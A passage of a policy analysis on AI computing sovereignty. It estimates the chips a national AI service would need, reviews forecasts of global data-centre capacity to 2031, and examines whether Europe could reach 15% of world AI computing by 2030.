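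Open-weight models give more protection for less money. Nobody can switch off a model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own chips. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on two servers with eight H100s each, which together draw about 20 kilowatts. The country still depends on others to release better models. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, which may be awkward for governments that want to avoid depending on either the United States or China.

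### Whether most countries need a training cluster

A common objection to national clusters is that few countries have any use for them. Most ministries, hospitals and companies want to run good models, perhaps after fine-tuning them on local data, but lack the staff to do it. The World Bank's finding that free cloud credits often go unused in developing countries supports this. A government that buys 10,000 chips before it has trained engineers may leave expensive hardware idle.

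The amount of computing a basic national service needs is surprisingly small. Suppose a million people each use 10,000 tokens a day on a model like DeepSeek-V3:

chips = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

That is about 116,000 tokens a second. A model with 37 billion active parameters would need about 90 H100s to generate them, assuming 10% utilisation because inference often waits for memory. Three times as many, or about 270, would cover busy hours. They would draw about a third of a megawatt and cost around $12 million by Epoch AI's figures, less than 3% of the cost of a data centre that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 8.6 months.

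Supporters of larger programmes can reply that use won't stay this low, because AI agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a chatbot. If each person used a million tokens a day, the service would need about 26,000 H100s, more than twice as many as that training run. OpenAI already used about half of its computing for inference in 2025. A country that plans only for chatbots could therefore be renting most of its computing abroad again within a few years. A cut-off would then immediately stop work in hospitals and offices, not just delay a model.

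Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that local infrastructure may attract researchers and engineers, who then create more demand. That is plausible for a country with strong universities, but they don't show that infrastructure attracts talent elsewhere.

The objection seems right about the order of spending for most countries. Skills, open-weight models and a few hundred chips bring benefits quickly, and governments can add more as demand grows. Europe differs because it has developers that train large models. The French company Mistral AI invested billions in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026, when there was still no formal call for bids for the gigafactories.

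### Forecasts to 2031

*Europe 2031* is a scenario about what happens if Europe does too little about AI. In it, the US government rations Europe's access to computing, and American AI companies buy up European carmakers, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. *Europe 2031* clearly favors building more in Europe, but the assumptions of its compute forecast are published, so readers can check the forecast separately from the story.

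One forecast has AI data centres worldwide growing from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to around 373 by 2031. Growth slows from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The forecast assumes there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, a little more than the forecast requires.

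| Region | Default share in 2031 | Default capacity (gigawatts) | Share if Europe aims for 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 255 | About 60% |
| China | 15% | 56 | 13.5% |
| Europe | Just over 5% | 21 | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 11% | 41 | Slightly under 11% |

The European figure is based on a database of existing and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts, and on the assumption that companies will build most of what they have announced. France would have 37% of the European total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028, then fall as other regions grow faster.

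Europe 2031 starts from a current European share of roughly 5%, which looks too high. It forecasts only about 2 gigawatts in Europe at the end of 2026, which would be 3% of the world total if that total grows 2.2-fold this year, to 66 gigawatts. The database may miss some sites, including ordinary cloud data centres with some AI chips. Either way, a rise to 8% in two years would require Europe to build much faster than it has so far.

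The forecast for the rest of the world also goes well beyond known plans. Gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 gigawatts, but the forecast share of 11% would be 41 gigawatts. Smaller projects in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan would have to supply much of the difference. The forecast was also made before there was clear evidence of how the American licences for Malaysia and Brazil will work.

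Measuring capacity in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's share of current capacity at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's import data suggest its share of computing power is about 10%. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between these two estimates of computing power, because the ownership data used in Europe 2031 exclude smuggled chips. China's share of computing power in 2031 could therefore be well below 15% unless Huawei's chips become much more efficient.

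### The 15% target

Several groups now want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which independent experts wrote between May and September, set this target for 2030. Its contributors include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed the same figure on 30 November.

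The target of 15% of computing capacity by 2030 is not yet EU policy. Cuomo (2026), in *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*, calls it the Commission's plan, but EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that the Commission will only review the envoy's recommendations, which include steps for the next 12 months and goals for 2030.

Europe's capacity would have to grow faster than the world's by enough to multiply its share:

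Europe's yearly growth = world's yearly growth × (15% ÷ starting share)^(1/4)

The exponent reflects the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The table starts with 2 gigawatts in Europe and 66 worldwide. Its first row treats Europe 2031's figure of 373 gigawatts as the total at the end of 2030, which fits that forecast's growth rates. The second row assumes growth doesn't slow.

| World growth per year | World total, end of 2030 | 15% of it | Europe's required growth per year |
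|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold (Europe 2031) | 373 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 2.3-fold |
| 2.2-fold (current rate continues) | 1,550 gigawatts | 230 gigawatts | 3.3-fold |

Even in the easier case, Europe needs 28 times its present capacity in four years. If it really starts with 5% of the total, or 3.3 gigawatts, it still needs to double its capacity every year. It would also have to get about 18% of the world's new capacity over those years, measured by power. Europe 2031 assumes that chip factories will already be running close to their limits, so most of the chips Europe gets would otherwise have gone to the United States.

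At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the additional 54 gigawatts would cost about $2 trillion, or $500 billion a year. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The €30 billion gigafactory programme would pay for about 0.9 gigawatts at today's prices, less than 2% of what the target requires, so private companies would have to pay for nearly all of the new capacity.

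Given construction times, Europe looks very unlikely to reach a 15% share by the end of 2030. A German site approved in January 2027 would start operating in mid-2030 if it took the average 42 months, and would reach full capacity a year later. Sites in Finland or at prepared French locations could open sooner. Europe 2031 expects most of the extra capacity in its ambitious scenario to arrive in 2030 and 2031, and only if Europe decides in 2026 to build it. A share between 5 and 8% is more realistic if companies complete the projects they have announced.

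Even if Europe reached the target, it would also control less computing than it hosts, because the ambitious scenario counts all data centres in Europe, regardless of who owns them, and relies partly on attracting American AI companies. If American companies operated 56% of the new capacity by value, as they do in the AI projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues studied, Europe could host 15% of the world's AI computing but operate less than 7% of it.
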